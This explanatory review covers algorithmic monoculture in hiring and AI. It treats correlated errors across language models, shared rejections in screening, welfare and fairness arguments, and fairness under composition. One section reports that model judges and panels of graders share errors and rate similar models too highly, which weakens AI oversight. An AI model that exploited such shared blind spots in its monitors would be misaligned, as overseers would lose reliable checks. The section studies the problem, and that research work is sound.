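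For the reanalysis, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* treats applications as coming from one person if they shared a name, race, gender, age bracket and a few other traits. The assumption that employers decide independently predicted the results well. Among the fictitious people with four applications, 28.9% heard from no employer, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Among those with ten, 3.2% heard from none, compared with a predicted 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.69). The researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single provider.

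The researchers acknowledge that the two datasets differ. Kline and colleagues studied entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics positions ranged up to director level and drew applicants from around the world. An employer's call also comes later in the hiring process than a passing score and happens less often. The comparison also involved some shared software. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider to host their applications, although this does not mean the provider scored them.

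A more serious problem is that the fictitious applicants had almost no fixed traits that could lead employers to the same decision. Kline and colleagues designed them to be plausible candidates and assigned their work histories at random, so two applications from the same "person" could list different jobs. They also supplied passing answers to any personality test an employer required. The traits that stayed fixed had small effects. For instance, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Even if all 108 companies had used identical screening software, their decisions about these applicants might have looked nearly independent.

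Applicants carry their strengths and weaknesses from one application to the next, so the same people could be rejected repeatedly even if employers share no vendor. Suppose 16% of applicants have some trait that most employers dislike, and each position independently rejects 87% of them but only 33% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is then about 42%, as in the pymetrics data. About 10% of people with four applications would fail at all four, and about 4% of people with ten would fail at all ten, which are the rates the researchers observed. Applicants may not actually be divided in this way, but the example shows that the observed rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

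Bommasani and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that human recruiters at different firms often agree because they need similar skills or hold similar prejudices, but expected some variety to remain because firms' needs differ and some firms are much more biased than others. Kline and colleagues support the point about bias, estimating that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The pymetrics study has no figure for how much variety remains when real applicants face unrelated screening systems, and it needs one for comparison.

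The researchers also had no independent measure of applicants' ability. If the games detect something that makes people worse at most of these jobs, a different vendor might reject the same people, perhaps with good reason. If the games mostly record how someone played on one day, sharing a vendor repeats a chance result across employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that the overlap need not raise unemployment in either case, because the same number of people go without work if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed.

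The 330-day rule could help separate some of these explanations. Researchers could compare any people who applied twice within the period, using one set of results, with any who applied again after it expired and replayed the games. If decisions agree less often for the second group, even when the jobs and models are similar, reusing a single record accounts for part of the excess. If they agree equally often, the cause is more likely to be something stable about the applicants or about how the games measure them. Researchers would have to test the same people with another vendor's assessment to tell those two apart.

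## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers who buy screening software from different vendors may still turn away the same applicants if the language models inside those products make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, each of which ranks models by their scores on a set of multiple-choice questions. HELM, a Stanford project, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The other leaderboard, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of which had more answer options than HELM's.

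### Picking the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. The Hugging Face questions have between three and ten options, and with *k* options the chance of agreeing at random is 1/(k − 1). This averages 12.7% over all the questions, but the observed rate was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

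Some of this agreement arises because the models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, for example, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two. On those questions, a buyer who used both to get a second opinion would hardly ever have received a different answer.

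Kim and colleagues then estimated how strongly each feature of a pair of models was associated with agreement on wrong answers, holding the other features constant. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Firms that each choose a leading model may therefore end up with similar errors even if the models come from different companies.

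The chance rates assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is seldom true. Test writers often include a wrong answer that looks right, and a model that can rule out the implausible options will pick that one when it errs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this could make accurate models agree more.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers to a question would coincide by chance. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so part of this excess may arise because some questions are harder than others.

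Models can favor the same wrong answers without all failing on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the systemic failure rate was 1.6%. Even so, the most popular answer among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone, which scored 90.5%.

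### When one model grades another

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge without an answer key relies on what it learned in training, so it may accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

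To study this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It starts from the agreement that two unrelated models would show given their accuracy. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer, and each question has *k* options, the expected agreement is

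c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, if their errors are spread evenly. CAPA is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the models actually fill:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement from the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if their top choices differ.

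Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A developer who avoids using a model to grade itself may therefore still get a biased grade from a similar model. The experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the bias, because Goel and colleagues couldn't make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its abilities.

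Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, was higher among the more accurate models, in line with what Kim and colleagues found.

Using a panel of judges helps less if the judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with an effective panel size. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

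n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Their main panel had ten judges, five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as only 3.5 independent judges. They also tested a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. When judging which of two responses was better, each of these models was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. This panel was still right far more often than the ten weaker judges, so diversity alone is not a good basis for choosing a panel.

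Wrong reference answers could account for part of the 0.56 correlation. When judges are this accurate, even a few wrong reference answers make up a large share of their apparent errors, and all good judges will have those errors in common. Suppose each judge appears to be wrong on 8% of items, but on half of these the judge is right and the reference answer is wrong. The correlation would then be about 0.48 even if the judges' real errors were independent.

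### Hiring, forecasts and open-ended answers

The risk to people depends on how these patterns affect decisions about them. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They tested whether the models behave as a monoculture or show multiplicity. Under multiplicity, equally accurate models give different answers about the same person, so the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. The results fell between the two. The models were similar, but it was rare for every model to fail the same person and leave them no recourse. Changing the prompt also changed some of a model's predictions, so two employers using the same model could still reach different decisions.

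In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues found that far more applicants were rejected by every employer than chance would predict, even when the employers used different models. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, and assumed that every employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers with the same job description ranked the résumés at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, they would all reject the same 75%. When they used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes, since the résumés may have been poor fits for the job. The rate also depends heavily on how many applicants each employer interviews.

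In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

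A high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems here, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters ignore the questions and toss separate coins to choose between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86, since both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is "yes" and too high whenever it is "no". A fairer comparison would use individual human forecasts of the same questions. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is more direct evidence of a common bias. Spiro found no sign that this bias had spread to Metaculus forecasters after the release of ChatGPT, although the test could easily have missed a small effect.

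In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests with no wrong answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and scored how close two answers were. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The paper won a best paper award from NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference.

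Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will always be more similar than answers to unrelated requests, because they share a subject and a format. They reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models and examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence, compared with about 61% of all pairs that answered the same request. The excess similarity is therefore real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

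Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the models favor comparing time to a river. The river appeared in 90% of the original models' metaphors and 80% of those from 15 newer models. But people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would make it given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of the responses.

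### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that whether measurements like these show any excess agreement can depend on the choice of null model. The baselines they challenge include the one in the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

Their own null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. The probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

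Pr(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and dᵢ is the question's difficulty, with higher values for easier questions. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If aᵢ is 1 and θⱼ is 0.5, a model has an 84% chance on an easy question with dᵢ = 0.5, but only a 16% chance on a hard one with dᵢ = −1.5. Given ability and difficulty, the models' answers are independent under the formula. Jo and colleagues subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 or 0, and check whether the differences for two models are correlated. They fit the formula to each answer option separately, so it can also account for tempting wrong answers.

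Jo and colleagues tried four null models on data from HELM and Hugging Face. They found substantial excess correlation when they used the baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, or a version of the formula without the difficulty term. When they included that term, most of the excess shrank, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

For example, two models might answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, each missing 10 easy and 50 hard questions.

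| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Missed by each model | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Expected to be missed by both, given difficulty | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Expected to be missed by both, from overall error rates | | | 18 |

If the models' errors are independent within each difficulty group, the two models will miss about 26 of the same questions, rather than the 18 (0.3 × 0.3 × 200) that their overall error rates predict. An analyst who ignores difficulty would count eight more shared errors than expected, while one who accounts for it would count no excess. If the models had missed 21 of the same questions, the first analyst would find more overlap than expected and the second would find less.

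Jo and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a rich enough null model can explain away any agreement between models. An analyst can sort the questions by exactly which models answer them correctly. Two models give four types of question: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. For *m* models there are at most 2ᵐ types. Within a type, every model's result is fixed, so learning one model's result doesn't help predict another's, and the models count as independent. This is true even of two identical models. When Jo and colleagues made their formula richer by giving models several kinds of ability, the leftover correlations moved toward zero on both leaderboards.

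The other difficulty is that the analyst has to estimate how hard a question is from the models' own answers, so the formula can miss the similarity in a population of similar models. Suppose the two models in the example are near copies that both miss the same 60 questions. If the data contain no other models, the formula will rate those 60 as extremely hard and the other 140 as extremely easy, and the two models will share no more errors than it predicts. If other models answer many of the 60 correctly, the formula will rate those questions as easier, and the copies will share more errors than it predicts.

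When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation was little more than noise, but it grew as they added models from other companies. They found the same pattern in models they trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty models of one type, called random forests, looked unrelated until the researchers added other types.

HELM's low excess could therefore mean that its models err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that their shared weaknesses are mistaken for difficulty. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which is correct. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters that seemed to reflect the models' developers and base models rather than a specialty such as mathematics. They argue that a null model shouldn't adjust for this common origin, and conclude that the Hugging Face models do show some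 monoculture. They advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to treat as ordinary, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable null models.

One possible way around the problem is to estimate difficulty from models outside the group under study. Hossain and colleagues used their weaker judges to estimate how hard each item was, then adjusted the error correlation among six leading judges for difficulty. The correlation hardly changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell slightly on another (from 0.42 to 0.38), which suggests that leading models share errors for reasons other than general difficulty. But on the first dataset, the errors of leading and weaker judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so the weaker judges' results did not predict well which items the leading ones would find hard. The adjustment might have made little difference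 there even if difficulty explained most of the overlap.

The choice of null model doesn't change the observed agreement. In the example, both models miss the same 26 questions whether an analyst expected 18 or 26. If those questions were qualified applicants and the only two employers used these models to screen them, 26 people would get no interview. The cause of the shared errors matters more for choosing a fix. A third employer with a different kind of model might accept applicants whom the first two reject because of a shared flaw, but a résumé that every available model misjudges may need a human reader.

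## Is it worse for people when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm?

A shared hiring algorithm can hurt even the employers who use it, including when it makes fewer mistakes than their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that under some conditions each employer gains by adopting the more accurate shared algorithm whatever its rivals do, yet all of them end up with worse hires than if none had adopted it.

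### Why firms may adopt an algorithm that leaves them worse off

In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms have only imperfect rankings. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's recruiter, or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. The firms hire in a random order. Each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

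Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a number φ. A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire then depends on both firms' choices:

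| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it and get 1.233 each. They would have got 1.241 each if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's trip slower.

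The loss comes from the second firm's hire. If that firm uses the same ranking as its rival, it has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter, it would often get that recruiter's first choice, because the two rankings often put different candidates first. The first choice from a separate ranking can be better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate one. In such cases, a committee filling two posts would do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting. A firm that adopts the algorithm also harms its rival, because a more accurate competitor leaves weaker candidates behind, and the firm has no reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to adopt.

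Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if both effects are present, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off. Both effects are always present in the Mallows model, and also when there are three candidates and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. But in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates a firm does better using its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it.

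The losses in these examples are small. Firms that share an algorithm lose 0.7% in the table above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The price of anarchy is the best total value that firms could achieve divided by the total they reach when each pursues its own interest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* cites a generalization of the 2021 model in which this ratio is at most two and usually much lower, though a ratio of two would mean losing half the best possible value.

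Welfare here means only the total value of the people the firms hire, so the model gives no weight to what happens to rejected candidates. It also assumes that recruiters make errors independently of one another. Real recruiters share prejudices, and different language models share errors, so firms that stopped sharing an algorithm would probably gain less than the model predicts.

### Exclusion from a whole sector

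Creel and Hellman made the moral case for the applicants in 2022. They call a decision arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when an employer hires only people who enjoy puns. In their view, one employer's arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the applicant, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong for other reasons.

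Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when many employers use it. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a model's training data all happened to be poor employees. The model may learn to reject that college's graduates, and if a whole sector relies on the model, a well-qualified graduate may find no work in that sector. Creel and Hellman argue that losing so much opportunity is a serious harm that needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers might not be justified if the harm is great enough. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform rather than search for every arbitrary feature.

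Creel has since used contractualism to develop the argument in a manuscript that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* discusses. In contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, the test of an arrangement is whether the people affected could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject shared screening if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to add some randomness. In a 2025 talk for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar*, Creel asked whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. In the manuscript, she argues that the harm can't be reduced to discrimination.

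In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2024), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue more broadly that equal opportunity requires many opportunities open to many different people. They also argue that it is urgent to relieve severe bottlenecks, the narrow points people have to pass through to reach many opportunities.

### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

Creel's argument requires an alternative that excludes fewer people. A labor market may not have such an alternative if exclusion means not getting a job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market with many firms and fewer jobs than applicants, in which every firm fills all its jobs and applicants have their own preferences among firms. A firm's estimate of an applicant is her true value *v* plus an error *X*. All firms have the same error for a given applicant under monoculture, while each firm has a separate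 error under polyculture.

Peng and Garg study stable matchings, in which no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they have. In their model, all firms then have the same cutoff score, and each applicant takes her favorite among the firms where she clears it. With *m* firms, she gets a job if

v + X > P_mono under monoculture, or

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P_poly under polyculture,

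where P_mono and P_poly are the cutoffs. Separate errors give applicants more chances to clear the bar, so firms have to set a higher one or they would hire more people than they have jobs for. Suppose two firms have jobs for half the applicants, and all applicants are equally good. With one shared score, the cutoff lets through the top 50%. With separate scores, each firm lets through about 29%, since 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. Half the applicants go without a job either way.

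Toups and colleagues use a baseline that keeps each firm's rejection rate the same, so independent errors mean that more people get at least one acceptance. That calculation suits interviews better than jobs, because if the number of jobs is fixed, firms that stop sharing an algorithm can change who gets hired but not how many people do.

In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at their favorite firm, because an applicant whose score clears one firm's cutoff clears every firm's. Under polyculture, many people settle for a lower choice. The people who do worse under monoculture include strong applicants who receive one bad evaluation and have no second chance. Their jobs go to weaker applicants with lucky scores. Some strong applicants are more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but also more likely to get no job, so which system they prefer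 depends on how they feel about risk.

Employers do better under polyculture in this model. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, even though each firm's scores contain errors. An applicant's highest score decides whether she gets a job, and when there are many scores, the highest contains about the same amount of luck for everyone, so true value determines who is hired. This result depends on very large errors being rare. In follow-up work, Peng and Garg found that polyculture can amount to random hiring when such errors are common.

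They also simulated markets in which five firms, with 1,000 places each, ranked 13,593 people from Texas using models that predicted whether a person's income was high. In 47 of 50 trials, firms using five different models chose more accurately than firms sharing one model, whichever of the five they shared. With data from California, this happened in only 19 of 50 trials, although firms using different models beat the average accuracy of firms sharing a model in 44. In every Texas trial, the people who got places were closer to their first choice when the firms shared a model.

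Monoculture also removes most of the advantage of applying widely, because each extra application receives the same score instead of the new evaluation it would get under polyculture. Peng and Garg note that students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a US college application service, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

### Does sharing make exclusion more likely?

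Raghavan helped start the formal study of monoculture and later defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan argue that the risk of being rejected by every firm gives no clear reason to prefer polyculture. They point out that an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same ranking, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, its runner-up may be the top candidate left for the next.

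In one example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 hires first. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. If they use separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 ranks B above C, or in the six where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 ranks A above C. That makes 12 of 36, so C's risk of getting no job is one third under both systems. The calculation assumes that every ranking is equally likely, and the result would be different for a real algorithm that consistently ranked C low.

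The same reasoning applies to social groups. Suppose 90 firms will each hire one of 100 candidates, ten of whom belong to some group. With a shared ranking, nobody in the group gets a job only if the algorithm puts all ten at the bottom. Under polyculture, a candidate can miss out even if every firm ranks her second, provided that each firm has a different favorite. The whole group can therefore be shut out without all 90 algorithms putting its members at the bottom, which would be far less likely than one algorithm doing so.

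Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the answer depends on what is known about the algorithms. If nothing is known, any ten people are equally likely to be the ones without jobs under either monoculture or polyculture. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, only monoculture is certain to shut out a whole group. If no algorithm does this, only polyculture could shut out a whole group, and it would do so by chance. They see no reason to think any of these cases is more realistic than the others.

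Shutting out every member of a group is extreme, however, and discrimination cases more often concern lower selection rates. A shared algorithm with a moderate bias would apply it at every firm, while different biases in separate algorithms might partly offset one another. But Hedden and Raghavan note that an auditor may find bias more easily in a single ranking than in the combined effect of many.

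Critics could instead argue that polyculture is fairer because it gives more people some chance of a job, while a fixed shared ranking determines in advance who gets hired. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that separate algorithms may leave nothing to chance except the order in which firms hire. They also question whether spreading chances is always fair. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and people with unequal claims unequal chances. If two candidates' merits entitle them to chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer to that ideal than giving them 50% each.

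This reply works when candidates clearly differ in merit. But if two candidates' fair chances were 60% and 40%, giving each a 50% chance would be closer to fair than guaranteeing selection to one of them. Many applicants near a cutoff are probably similar enough for this to matter.

Another worry is that monoculture would leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that polyculture can also exclude someone repeatedly. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is still left without a job. Their reply is weaker when a vendor reuses old results, as pymetrics did.

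### What separate algorithms can discover

Hedden and Raghavan concede that polyculture can gather more information, and they consider this a better objection to monoculture than the objection that it excludes people. Separate evaluations may catch a good candidate whom one algorithm would miss, and they also lead different firms to try different people. If a hiring platform stops showing someone's profile because the first few recruiters ignored it, nobody may ever learn that the person was good.

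In a simulation, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates, each time picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups together identify the better option more often.

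Firms have to experiment to some extent even under monoculture, because only one can hire the top candidate and the rest have to look further down the list. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds, firms under polyculture still hired better people overall and ended up with fewer mistakes about which candidates were best.

Their reply is to combine the separate algorithms into one ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms sharing an ensemble made the best hires, firms with separate estimates came a close second, and firms sharing one ordinary estimate came last. The ensemble pools everyone's information for every decision, while a firm with a separate algorithm uses only its own. In the repeated hiring simulation, the ensemble also made better hires than polyculture and identified the best candidates about equally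 well.

Such an ensemble may be hard to build. Averaging the judgments of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which is the work the algorithm was supposed to save. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this but expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. An ensemble also doesn't address Creel's complaint, because a person with a low combined score has a low score everywhere.

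### Where places are not fixed

The argument from fixed jobs applies only when one person's success takes a place from someone else. Voice assistants are different, because a product can understand one person's speech and still understand another's. If the failures of the speech services that Toups and colleagues studied had overlapped less, more users would have had a product that worked, without making anyone else worse off.

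Similarly, if two diagnostic tools each miss 10% of tumors and always miss the same ones, 10% of patients with tumors get no warning. If the tools' errors are independent, only 1% get no warning, but more healthy patients get at least one false alarm. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because these fields are organized differently from hiring.

They do extend their argument to loans, reasoning that lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend. But a lender that can raise more money may serve everyone who meets its standard. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good borrowers. If they share an algorithm, 20% of good borrowers get no loan, but if their errors are independent, only 0.8% do. If each lender also wrongly accepts 20% of bad borrowers, independent errors raise the share of bad borrowers who can get a loan from 20% to 49%. The lenders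 might respond to the losses by raising their standards, which would shut out some good borrowers again.

Places are not fixed in this sense when employers screen job applications. Suppose three employers receive applications from the same people, and their recruiters each have time to read half. If all three use the same screening algorithm, half the applicants never reach a human reader. If the algorithms select independently, that falls to one applicant in eight, although the recruiters read just as many applications. For Creel, having a chance at the job means reaching a human reader. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* suggests that some people might have to apply very widely to reach one.

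Hedden and Raghavan object that even a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They think passing a screen is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though it might give them confidence or interview practice.

### The incentive to differ

Firms that share an algorithm don't have to follow it in the same way. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose two firms can interview one candidate each, and the two best candidates have a 90% and a 60% chance of passing any interview. If both firms interview the stronger candidate, each has a 45% chance of hiring her and at least one job stays empty. If one firm switches to the other candidate, its chance rises to 60%, and the expected number of hires rises from 0.9 to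 1.5. Baek and colleagues find that when interviews are scarce, firms that respond to one another in this way do almost as well as a central planner could. But a firm needs to know how many rivals are pursuing a candidate, and its own records seldom show this, so the platform may have to publish it. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms and people in other markets to face similar pressure to differ from their rivals. Drug companies wouldn't all pursue the compound that a shared algorithm ranks first, because only one can patent it. People who use generative AI have to balance making the best content against standing out from competitors, a case Raghavan has analyzed using game theory.

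### Which disagreements are about facts?

Baek and colleagues' result bears on whether the number of people hired stays the same under monoculture. It does if firms move down the list until every job is filled, but it may not if they all interview the same few people and then stop. Data on unfilled jobs could help settle this. Other open factual questions are how independent the alternatives to a shared algorithm would be, how often a human reader changes the outcome, and whether anyone would build a good ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that move toward or away from monoculture, which could answer some of these questions.

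Even if everyone agreed on the facts, a moral disagreement would remain. Creel's argument requires an alternative that reduces exclusion rather than moving it to other people. If exclusion means having no job and the number of jobs is fixed, ending monoculture only moves it. Her argument can still succeed in such a market if human consideration is valuable in itself, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is. People may also disagree about whether someone left without work by one unlucky evaluation has a stronger complaint than someone left without work after losing to a different rival at each firm.

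## Can systems that are each fair be unfair together?

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that systems that are each fair can be unfair under composition, which here means combining their decisions into one outcome for a person. An auditor who tests each system separately and approves the group if all of them pass may therefore approve a group that treats people unfairly.

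Dwork and Ilvento work mainly with individual fairness, which they define mathematically. Let p_u be the probability that a system says yes to person *u*, and let D(u, v) be a number from 0 to 1 for how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task. The system is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

Two equally suited people have a distance of 0, so they must get the same chance. Dwork and Ilvento take D as given but acknowledge that finding such a measure is the main obstacle to using the definition in practice.

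### Two fair advertisers and one space

Suppose a web page has space for one advertisement, and a recruiter and a seller of household goods compete for it. A new parent and a colleague without children are equally qualified for the job, so the recruiter bids for each of them 50% of the time. The seller bids for the parent 80% of the time and for the colleague 20% of the time, which is fair for its own purpose if their interest in household goods differs that much. The seller always outbids the recruiter, so the job ad appears only when the seller stays out:

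- for the parent, (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10% of the time
- for the colleague, (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

The recruiter treats the two people identically, but one sees the job ad four times as often as the other. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks where some people are partly similar, there are individually fair systems that produce this kind of result, whatever rule decides which advertiser wins the space. The theorem doesn't mean that every pair of advertisers will conflict, but Dwork and Ilvento cite a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because some groups' attention was in high demand.

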